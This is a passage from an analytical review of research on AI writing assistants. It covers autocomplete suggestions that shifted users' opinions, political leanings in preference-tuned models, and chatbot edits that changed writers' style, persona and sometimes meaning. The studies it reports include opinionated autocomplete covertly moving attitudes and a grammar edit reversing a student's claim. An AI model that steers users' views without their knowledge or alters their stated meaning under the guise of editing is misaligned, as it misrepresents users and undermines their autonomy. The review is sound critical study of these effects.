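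| Country guessed correctly, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Country guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Always guessing the larger group would have been right for about 55% of the emails, so 60% is little better than guessing. Emails about leave rarely mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's culture, so the suggestions probably changed people's phrasing as well as their subject matter. But stock phrases could account for much of this. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well", and two people who accept the same greeting will sound alike even if neither has adopted the other's culture.

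The paper's claim that Indians moved towards American writing more than Americans moved towards Indian writing has weaker support. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues don't test whether those two figures differ. Their other tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as if they were independent, which is also a problem in Padmakumar and He's experiment.

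Indian writers also took more of their text from the model, an average of 53% compared with 42% for Americans, which alone could explain the difference. The researchers consider this heavier use part of the finding, which is reasonable for studying what happens when people in India get such a tool. But it leaves open whether each suggestion influenced Indians more than it influenced Americans.

Vocabulary did change in only one direction. Without suggestions, Indian essays used a less varied vocabulary than American ones. Suggestions closed the gap by making the vocabulary of the Indian essays more varied, without changing that of the American essays. It is debatable whether a more varied vocabulary is a Western style.

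The paper's examples show what writers might lose. One person writing without suggestions described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, liked it "because of the lights and sweets" and mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". These were different people, so we don't know what the second would have written alone. The paper says the assisted essays left out details such as firecrackers, but the second person's essay mentions fireworks and diyas, the traditional lamps.

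Three of the 36 Indian writers with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still have landed in the assisted group by chance about 21% of the time. The share who chose Christmas as a favourite barely differed, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. The evidence that people changed their stated favourites is therefore much weaker than the evidence that their essays became more alike.

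### Who saved more time

Suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indians (from 278 to 180 seconds) and by 30% for Americans (from 232 to 161 seconds). The difference between the two groups' savings was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted.

That measure divides a person's overall writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.3 words per second, the one who accepts one suggestion scores 0.3 and the one who accepts three scores 0.1, even if the suggestions saved both the same amount of time. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower regardless of how much the suggestions helped them.

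Agarwal and colleagues also argue that Indians had to correct the model more often. Indian writers changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They report this gap as highly significant, but they tested it by treating 100 random resamples of the same data as 100 new observations. The percentages typically varied by more than four points between resamples, so the gap could easily be chance. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, and the study doesn't establish that either gained more.

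### Suggestions with a chosen opinion

GPT-4o preferred pizza by default. In other experiments, researchers have given a model an opinion and measured how much writers adopt it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had suggestions from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants couldn't see these instructions. The researchers inserted one instruction before the participant's text and another before the participant's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow the participant's own argument.

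Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they probably refer to odds. In that case, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% in the control group to about 44% with the favourable assistant, and the share of critical sentences rose from 38% to about 55% with the critical one.

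Convenience can explain only part of the shift. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the shift in the posts. Simply having an assistant, which the control group didn't, can't explain these results, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

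Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that people would then feel committed to them. After the task, they asked participants to recall their earlier opinions, but the assistants had shifted those answers too. The study can therefore compare groups but can't measure how any one person's opinion changed.

### A second study, with warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people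 who wrote without AI input. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes moved less, so new information can't account for the whole effect.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. They had still seen the suggestions while deciding what to write, so an assistant might influence people even if they use none of its text. But because these participants chose not to use the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group in ways other than seeing them.

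Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People's opinions shifted towards the positions in the suggestions, while the control group's did not. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the suggestions had also led people to write about their views in more biased ways.

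The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. They had expected the early warning to work, because similar warnings have reduced the influence of misinformation. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, co-author Mor Naaman calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations". Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might need to appear beside each biased suggestion, but these experiments didn't test that.

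Both studies measured attitudes soon after writing, so we don't know whether the shifts last or grow with daily use. Naaman co-wrote all three autocomplete studies described here, and several of his colleagues worked on two of them. The results on attitudes would be more convincing if an unconnected group replicated them.

### Whether tuning gives a model opinions

Researchers set the model's slant in the experiments on social media, testing and the four political topics. These experiments show that a model's leaning can pass to the people who write with it, but not that RLHF created a leaning in any model. The slant was also strong. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary writing assistant will usually be less one-sided, though people may use it every day.

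*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, provided early evidence that a tuned model can express one-sided opinions of its own. The researchers gave language models 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Text-davinci-003, the same tuned model that Padmakumar and He used, expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although Americans were divided about him.

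A modest preference among raters can produce such a result. Suppose half of a model's answers about a politician are approving, and raters choose the approving answer 62% of the time. Tuning with $\beta=0.1$ would raise the share of approving answers to about 99%, according to the exact solution for RLHF. This doesn't prove that ratings caused the Biden result, because RLHF was only one part of text-davinci-003's training.

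*PoliTune* (2024) tests preference tuning more directly. The researchers used DPO to train small open models on preference pairs that favoured either left-wing or right-wing answers. During training, they gave the models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Llama 3 8B moved towards whichever side its training pairs favoured, so preference tuning can shift a model's expressed opinions in either direction. But the researchers again chose the slant, so this doesn't show which way ordinary raters' choices would push a model.

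*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared how three open reward models, none of them deliberately slanted, scored paired left-wing and right-wing statements. All three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. Other things being equal, a language model trained to score well on any of the three would probably move to the left.

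The raters may still not be the source of that preference. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it can have a leaning before it learns from any comparisons, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues. If this explanation is right, replacing the raters might not remove the slant, because the tuning would partly reward opinions that came from ordinary text.

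Studies of finished chatbots disagree about the cause too. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested was economically left-wing and socially libertarian on the Political Compass. It attributes this mainly to training data, since the models differed little despite different training methods. That is plausible, but similar opinions could also come from similar instructions to raters or from copying between models.

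*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead links the leaning to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want. Most of the studies it reviews found a mild to strong left-wing bias, especially on polarised topics. But one that re-examined earlier results found a smaller bias, and another found left-wing views on some topics and right-wing views on others. A single position on the Political Compass can hide differences between topics, which matter to someone writing about one policy.

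Scores for paired left-wing and right-wing statements also don't show how a reward model would score an answer that takes neither side. If the reward model scored balanced answers highest, tuning could make a language model's suggestions more neutral, even though the language model leans left when it has to choose a side. That would be consistent with heavy users of GPT-4o-mini writing more neutral essays on money and happiness.

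## Asking a model to edit a finished draft

Someone who writes a full draft before opening a chatbot has already chosen an argument and the words for it, so the model should have less room to change either. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku edit 86 essays about self-driving cars, including the one that lost its "perhaps". They then compared the edits with the writers' own revisions.

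### The writers' own revisions

The essays come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, then wrote an opinion piece for or against them for a local newspaper. Students made up 86% of the writers, and most of the rest were postdocs and lecturers. A few days later, each writer received an expert's comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses and revised it at home. The average length rose from 516 words to 568.

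These revisions can serve as a counterfactual because each writer made them without a model. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the same comments, so the main difference is who revised the draft.

The counterfactual is a suitable comparison when a model is asked to improve an essay using comments. It is much less suitable when the model is asked to fix the grammar, because the writers were not proofreading. A proofreader's copy would be the right comparison for a grammar edit, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not have one.

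A large change isn't necessarily a distortion either, since writers change their own arguments. One draft about self-driving cars opens with a car accident that injured friends of the writer's roommate, weighs both sides, and ends with the writer wary of the technology. The writer's own revision shows what they wanted to argue. They kept the story almost word for word, argued outright that society should not popularise the cars, and added the loss of driving jobs as a reason. GPT-5 mini's general edit of the same draft instead supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology, though it kept the writer's refusal to buy such a car. It also attributed the accident partly to "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention", which the writer had not done.

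### Measuring how far an essay moved

Abdulhai and colleagues turned each draft and revision into an embedding, using a small model called MiniLM and, as a check, one from Google. They then plotted the essays in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the hundreds of dimensions in an embedding to the two directions in which the essays differ most. An arrow from draft to revision shows how far an essay moved along those two directions.

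The arrows for the human revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, mostly parallel, and ended in a part of the map with no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least.

PCA can make such a pattern look starker than it is. If the analysis includes both drafts and edits, a change that most of the edits share tends to become one of the two main axes, and the map then omits many of the ways the edited essays still differ. The axes also have no labels, so movement along them could reflect a new opinion about cars, a more formal style or both.

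The second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each word appears in two texts. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies and $M$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Suppose an editor changes "driving is cool" to "driving is appealing". Each word makes up a third of its text. "Driving" and "is" are equally frequent in both versions, so they add nothing to the divergence. "Cool" has a frequency of 1/3 in the first text and 1/6 in the average of the two texts, so it adds $\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 2=\tfrac{1}{3}$ to the first term. "Appealing" adds the same amount to the second. The divergence is the average of the two terms, 1/3, which is also the share of words that the editor replaced. It ranges from 0 for texts with identical word frequencies to 1 for texts with no words in common.

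Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general edits averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. The plots label these scores as distances, which usually means the square root of the divergence, so they may not correspond directly to the share of words replaced. Either way, the models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the writers did.

### What the models changed

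General edits by the three models had 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts. The writers' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. One draft begins by saying that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but that dying because the car made a mistake is not. Its writer kept that opening, while GPT-5 mini changed "is cool" to "might sound convenient".

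The edits also scored higher for both emotional and analytical language, which seems contradictory. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, according to a dictionary that lists the feelings associated with each word. Part of the explanation may be that this method counts words regardless of how they are used. When an editor replaces pronouns with nouns and adjectives, more of the essay's words can appear in the dictionary. An essay on road safety can then score as more emotional because it names more dangers and benefits, even if a reader finds it colder. Abdulhai and colleagues' explanation, that training for approval produces text meant to convince everyone, could still be right, but the word counts alone don't establish it.

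They also conclude that the models pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this on a reading of examples, not a count of positions across the 86 essays, and not all the examples fit. One writer concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini's general edit still argued against the cars, but its rewrite at a similar length claimed only that they "present serious trade-offs". Another writer favoured the cars and hoped that traffic incidents "could eventually cease". The same kind of rewrite weakened this to a claim that the cars could "significantly reduce" them.

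In these two essays, the model's edits softened one strong claim against self-driving cars and one for them. This resembles the neutral essays on money and happiness more than a push in favor of the cars. Human readers could test whether the pattern holds across the whole collection by rating each draft and edit for the position it takes and how strongly.

### Minimal edits and grammar edits

The paper claims that models change essays substantially even when users ask for minimal edits, which its main text describes as edits "that make only necessary corrections". But the instruction in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," and a model can follow that instruction by replacing most of the sentences.

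The results for this instruction, such as a 31% to 56% fall in pronouns, therefore show what happens when a user asks for a rewrite of the same length. They are still useful, since people often make such requests, but they don't show that models ignore requests for restraint. In one rewrite, GPT-5 mini added that the accident "has haunted me", a feeling the writer had not mentioned.

The instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" is a better test, and it moved the essays much less. On the MiniLM maps, the reported shifts for grammar edits are 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the two models' rewrites at a similar length.

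The expert's comments also increased the effect of the grammar instruction. Measured with Google's embeddings, grammar edits without the comments shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, about three times as large. A model given criticism of an argument along with a request to fix the grammar may try to address both. Abdulhai and colleagues do not mention the comments' effect when they state on their project website that models make larger shifts than people "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits."

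Individual edits can contain serious errors even when the average shift is small. The edit that removed "perhaps" also reversed the student's reason for waiting. The student had written that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Both statements can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are equal.

Claude also added a prediction that the tension of the transition would last until production costs fell. Neither change corrects a grammatical error. Replacing the student's "perks" and "cons" with more formal words was unnecessary, but it would have been harmless if Claude had kept them in the same order.

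Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion under the grammar and rewriting instructions, but they support this only with examples. The examples show that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but not how often this happens.

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) compared AI editing with human proofreading, using 450 short essays by English learners from nine native-language backgrounds. Human experts corrected the essays, as did a specialised program that changes as little as possible. GPT-4o mini was asked either to correct the grammar or to paraphrase while keeping the meaning and tone. GPT-4o then guessed each writer's native language, with names and places hidden.

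| Version | Word differences from the human correction | Native language guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's original | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Human correction | – | 85.1% |
| Specialised program | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, grammar | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, paraphrase | 54.2% | 28.7% |

Essays corrected by GPT-4o mini differed from the human-corrected versions twice as much as the uncorrected originals did. For example, a Hindi speaker wrote that learners search "the way how to learn english". The human expert changed this to "searches for the way to learn English", and GPT-4o mini changed it to "searches for ways to learn English". Both are grammatical, but the human correction keeps more of the writer's phrasing.

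This request included no expert comments, so they can't explain the extra changes. Uluslu and colleagues also show that automatic correction doesn't have to cause this problem, since the specialised program left almost as many traces of the writer's first language as the human experts did. Many learners would be glad to lose those traces, but someone who asks only for correct grammar hasn't asked to have them removed, and may not notice the difference between correcting an error and changing a habit.

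### Asking for the writer's voice

Users can also ask a model to preserve their voice. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested this on 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, drawn from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first instruction asked the model to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", the second only to rewrite it, and the third to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

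Van Nuenen measured 13 style markers, including contractions, commas, sentence length and vocabulary variety. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each marker in the same direction on average. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

The table gives the average size of the change across the markers, ignoring direction. The unit is Cohen's $d$, which expresses a change in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

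| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, keeping the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking the models to keep the writer's voice reduced the average change to the stories by 32%. The choice of model made a larger difference, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without that request than Claude or Gemini did with it. The models changed the stories about as much when told only to rewrite them as when told to improve them.

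The agreement on all 13 markers is weaker evidence than it seems. Three measure variety or repetition in vocabulary and two measure reliance on very common words, so a single habit, such as replacing repeated plain words with synonyms, could change several markers at once. Van Nuenen also chose the markers partly for their relevance to voice, and acknowledges that a different set might show less agreement.

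An average can also hide opposite effects on different writers. GPT-5.4 removed contractions from the transcripts of speech but added some to the written recollections, which had fewer to begin with. Editing towards a common style can therefore make one person's story more formal and another's less so.

Asking the model to keep the writer's voice reduced the increases in emotional words and word length by about 55%, but it reduced the losses of first-person pronouns and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "was") by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Contractions are an exception, since GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly increased them when asked to keep the voice. Someone who never writes "can't" might find that this change also misrepresents their voice.

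Asking Claude to keep the author's voice could also backfire. One person wrote about messaging a stranger online whose display name had worried them, and ended delighted that they had "made someone's day better!" Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and described the happiness as "Not proud, not accomplished", though the author never said they weren't proud. Claude seems to have tried to make the author's voice more expressive.

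The problem extended beyond one story. Claude reduced the variation between stories on 78% of 58 features of style when asked simply to improve them, and on 95% when asked to keep the voice. The rewrites from the second request were closer to the originals on average, but the stories had become more alike, perhaps because Claude applied the same idea of a personal voice to many of them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little or no such effect.

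To see how much of each writer's style survived, Van Nuenen compared every rewrite with all 300 originals, using patterns of letters and word length, and checked whether the closest match was the story it came from. When the prompt was an ordinary request to improve the story, the match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. The study had no human revisions for comparison, so it can't show whether a human editor asked to improve the same stories would have preserved more of their style.

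### Whether the meaning changed

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether models change a draft's meaning. In Van Nuenen's study, the rewrites had an average similarity to the originals of 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed form and left the content intact. Abdulhai and colleagues found large shifts and concluded that models alter what people mean, although much of their evidence comes from the same MiniLM embeddings that Van Nuenen used.

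The two studies' numbers are compatible, because a similarity that Van Nuenen calls high could appear as a long arrow on Abdulhai and colleagues' maps. If two embeddings have a length of 1, as is usual when researchers compare them by similarity, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$, where $s$ is their similarity. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, and 0.84 to about 0.57. On the maps, the shifts for rewrites at a similar length were between 0.22 and 0.35. The full shifts were probably larger, because flattening the embeddings onto two dimensions can only shorten distances, but nothing suggests that they were larger than Van Nuenen's.

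Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Van Nuenen compares the rewrites with unrelated stories, and almost any rewrite will be closer to its source than to a stranger's story. Abdulhai and colleagues compare theirs with human revisions of essays that all discuss self-driving cars. Those essays are similar to begin with, so even a modest change can move one outside the group. Human revisions are the better baseline for judging whether a model edits as the writer would.

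The texts and instructions differed too. An opinion piece has a position that an editor can weaken or reverse, while many personal stories do not. In the first instruction, Van Nuenen told the model to keep the meaning the same. Abdulhai and colleagues gave no such instruction, and the expert's comments gave the model reason to change the argument.

More importantly, neither kind of measurement is good at detecting a reversed claim. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain exactly the same words, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. Embeddings take word order into account, but the two sentences are otherwise the same, and the reversed sentence would be only one of about 26 in a typical draft. An edited essay could therefore argue the opposite of what its author believes and still score as highly similar to the draft.

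Van Nuenen's own results include changes beyond form. When asked to improve the stories, the models used fewer causal words such as "because" and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". Both changes were smaller, but still present, when the models were told to keep the writer's voice. Removing "because" can remove the writer's explanation of an event, and adding "I now realize" credits the writer with an insight they may not have had. In the stranger's story, Claude kept the topic and main events but changed some of the feelings.

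These studies show that chatbots change the style of a finished draft and sometimes change its claims, but they don't show how often the claims change. A direct test would list the claims in each draft and have readers check whether an edit kept, weakened, reversed or dropped each one, and whether it added any. The readers should check human corrections in the same way, without knowing whether a person or a chatbot made each edit. Better still, the writers could judge the edits themselves, since only they know whether a more fluent sentence still means what they intended.

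### The missing comparison before and after tuning

Neither study compares a model with and without RLHF. Every model that edited these essays and stories was a finished commercial product. Van Nuenen says the study can't separate the effects of the original training text, later tuning and the companies' default settings. Models from three companies moved the texts in similar directions, but, as with their shared metaphors, the similarity doesn't show what caused the changes.

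The effect of preference tuning should be easier to test on editing than on essay writing, because researchers can give the same draft to any number of models without recruiting new participants. They could give the 86 essays to versions of a model from just before and just after preference tuning, with the plain grammar instruction and no expert comments.

Researchers could also test the raters directly. The learner essays used by Uluslu and colleagues come with both a light human correction and a heavier one by GPT-4o mini. Researchers could show raters a learner's original essay, tell them the learner wanted only the grammar corrected, and ask them to choose between the two corrections. If raters usually chose the heavier one, a model tuned on their choices would learn to rewrite text when people had asked for corrections.

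## How AI assistance changes what readers think of the writer

People form an impression of a stranger from the way she writes. Readers may guess from a paragraph about immigration how strongly its author feels, how much she knows and whether she went to university. An AI assistant that rewrites the paragraph can change these impressions without changing its claims. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) calls this persona distortion and reports five studies in the United Kingdom that tested how large it is, whether writers mind it and whether it can be reduced.

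### Two paragraphs from every writer

The main study took place in June and July 2025. Its 1,501 writers resembled the UK population in age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions, drawn at random from a list of 100, with equal numbers leaning left and right. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible.

For each proposition, the writer marked her agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, choosing the model and the input at random. Models that received a rating or bullet points wrote a new paragraph of 100 to 150 words. The researchers told models that received the full paragraph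 to "improve" or "rewrite" it at the same length. The writer could edit the result until it reflected her opinion, and then chose which paragraph she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background. Each paragraph had about ten readers, and nobody told them that AI might be involved.

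Every comparison uses two paragraphs by the same person on the same proposition. This makes the study much stronger than the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who chose to rely on a model may already have differed from the control group. The main analysis excludes the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, because she would probably not have sent the other one. Including them didn't change the conclusions.

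### A more confident, better-educated writer

On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own, and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also thought the writers held more extreme opinions, were less angry, and had more education and higher incomes. The table lists some other effects.

| What readers judged | Change with AI assistance |
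|---|---|
| Optimism | +9.5 points |
| Clarity | +9.0 points |
| Relevance | +8.3 points |
| Friendliness | +4.5 points |
| Openness to changing their views | −0.7 points |
| Disgust | −3.1 points |
| Anger | −3.2 points |
| Education | odds of a higher level × 5.3 |
| Income | odds of a higher level × 4.4 |
| Native speaker of English | odds × 4.1 |
| White | odds × 1.1 |

Röttger and colleagues have revised the paper, which changed some figures slightly. The table uses an earlier version, which gave +22.7 for informativeness and +7.4 for confidence. For extremity, the current version gives +4.5 in its main results but +4.3 where it discusses what writers would tolerate. The earlier version gave +4.3 in both places, so the remaining +4.3 is probably a leftover.

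All 29 effects were statistically significant, but with 2.9 million ratings even a trivial change would be. Seeming 0.7 points less open to persuasion would do a writer little harm, but the changes in clarity, informativeness and apparent education are large enough to matter to an employer or an admissions office.

"Distortion" here means a departure from the impression the writer's own paragraph gave, which could itself be wrong. For example, a native speaker who types carelessly may look like a learner, and an assistant that fixes her spelling would correct that impression. To test accuracy, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. They report that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate.

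### Less difference between writers

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Ratings varied significantly less across the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings, for example, fell about 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5.

Researchers who analyse text by computer could lose information about writers in the same way. According to Nature Asia's summary, a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of them. The findings suggest that using language models could make it harder to find clues to a person's identity, personality and mental health in their language. Human readers still form an impression of the writer when those clues are weaker, but Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that they will more often form the same one, of a confident,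 cheerful graduate.

The size of the distortion depended heavily on what the model received. Across the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, the average absolute change in readers' ratings was 10.2 points when the model had only the writer's own numerical rating and 9.8 when it had her bullet points. With her full paragraph, the change was 5.9 points if the model was instructed to improve it and 4.5 if it was instructed to rewrite it. Listing the writer's reasons therefore reduced the distortion only slightly compared with giving a number alone, even though the list included what she wanted to argue. Much of the impression a person makes seems to depend on her wording, which the model receives only if she has already written something.

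People who write a draft before asking AI for help should expect roughly half as much distortion as people who give it notes. The average distortion barely differed between companies, at 8.4 points for Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek.

### What writers accepted

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases, and in just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience can't easily explain the preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

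Writers felt better represented by text that gave readers a less accurate picture of them. This can happen because a writer already knows what she thinks and can read her own doubts into a paragraph that doesn't express them, while a reader has only the text.

The researchers also asked writers whether they would be okay with AI changing how they came across, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Average ratings were 80.8 for seeming clearer, 72.5 for more informative, 71.7 for more relevant and only 35.0 for more politically extreme. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how others saw their opinions, emotions or background, but the paragraphs they approved had changed how readers saw all three.

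Röttger and colleagues describe a tension between what writers say and what they do, but I think it is milder than it appears. The questions were about distortion in general, while the average shift in extremity was between four and five points on a 100-point scale. Someone can object to being misrepresented and still reasonably accept a paragraph that is much clearer but slightly too forceful. The stakes were also low, because the paragraphs went to strangers in a study. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their reputation or job depends on the text.

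Writers tended to be more tolerant of larger distortions, with a correlation of 0.67 between the size of an effect and their tolerance for it. We would expect this if developers had trained models to please users, but also if they had simply trained them to write clearly, which most people want from a writing assistant.

### Warnings made no measurable difference

Writers might have accepted the distortions because they didn't know about them. In the second study, 669 new writers followed the same procedure, but most had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Some read about welcome effects, such as clearer writing, some about unwelcome effects, such as seeming more extreme and less open to changing their views, and some about both. A control group saw no warning.

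None of the warnings significantly changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Without a warning, they edited it 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8%. Each group had 154 to 185 writers, with three paragraphs each, so the study could easily have missed a change of five percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference for AI text, but their study rules out only ignorance of AI's general tendencies. Its warnings didn't cover what AI had done to the specific paragraph each writer was looking at. A writer could believe the warning and still not know that readers would find the AI version more extreme than her own. A better test would show her the impression each version is predicted to make on readers, and the researchers' next study produced a tool that could do this.

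### Selecting paragraphs that keep the writer's stance

The third study tried to reduce the distortion before the text reached the writer. It targeted extremity, which writers particularly disliked. Each of its 769 writers received three AI paragraphs in random order: an ordinary one, one from a model with extra instructions, and one that the researchers had selected from several candidates. The models always worked from bullet points, because these had produced the largest effect on extremity. A separate panel of 2,543 readers then rated the results.

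The extra instructions, 113 words long, told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told it not to distort the writer's stance. They didn't significantly reduce the effect (p = 0.08). They may have helped a little, but a user who adds a similar sentence to her prompt shouldn't rely on it.

Röttger and colleagues used reranking, which means generating several candidates and keeping the one that scores best. They trained two reward models, both based on GPT-4.1, on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a paragraph's author on the scale from 0 to 100. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place her if they saw the paragraph she had written herself. This prediction was the target, $s_{\text{target}}$.

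The assigned model then produced ten candidates through verbalized sampling, the technique of requesting several answers with their probabilities. For each candidate $k$, with predicted stance $s_k$, the researchers calculated how much further it was from the neutral midpoint than the target was:

$$\delta_k=|s_k-50|-|s_{\text{target}}-50|$$

They multiplied the size of this difference by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the target and by 0.448 if it was milder, then chose the candidate with the lowest result. They gave extreme candidates the larger weight because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate.

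Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate paragraph at 73 is 3 points more extreme, so its penalty is $0.688\times3$, or about 2.1. A candidate at 66 is 4 points milder, so its penalty is $0.448\times4$, or about 1.8. The method selects the milder paragraph even though the other is closer to the target.

The formula would give no penalty to a candidate at 30, because it is also 20 points from the middle, even though it argues for the opposite side. Such candidates are probably rare when the model has the writer's reasons, but a safer version would reject any candidate on the wrong side.

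On average, ordinary AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did, and reranking reduced this gap to 3.4 points. The reward models' predictions were less reliable for individual writers. On new data, they were off by an average of about 6 points for paragraphs and 9 for bullet points, which is comparable to the distortion they were supposed to correct.

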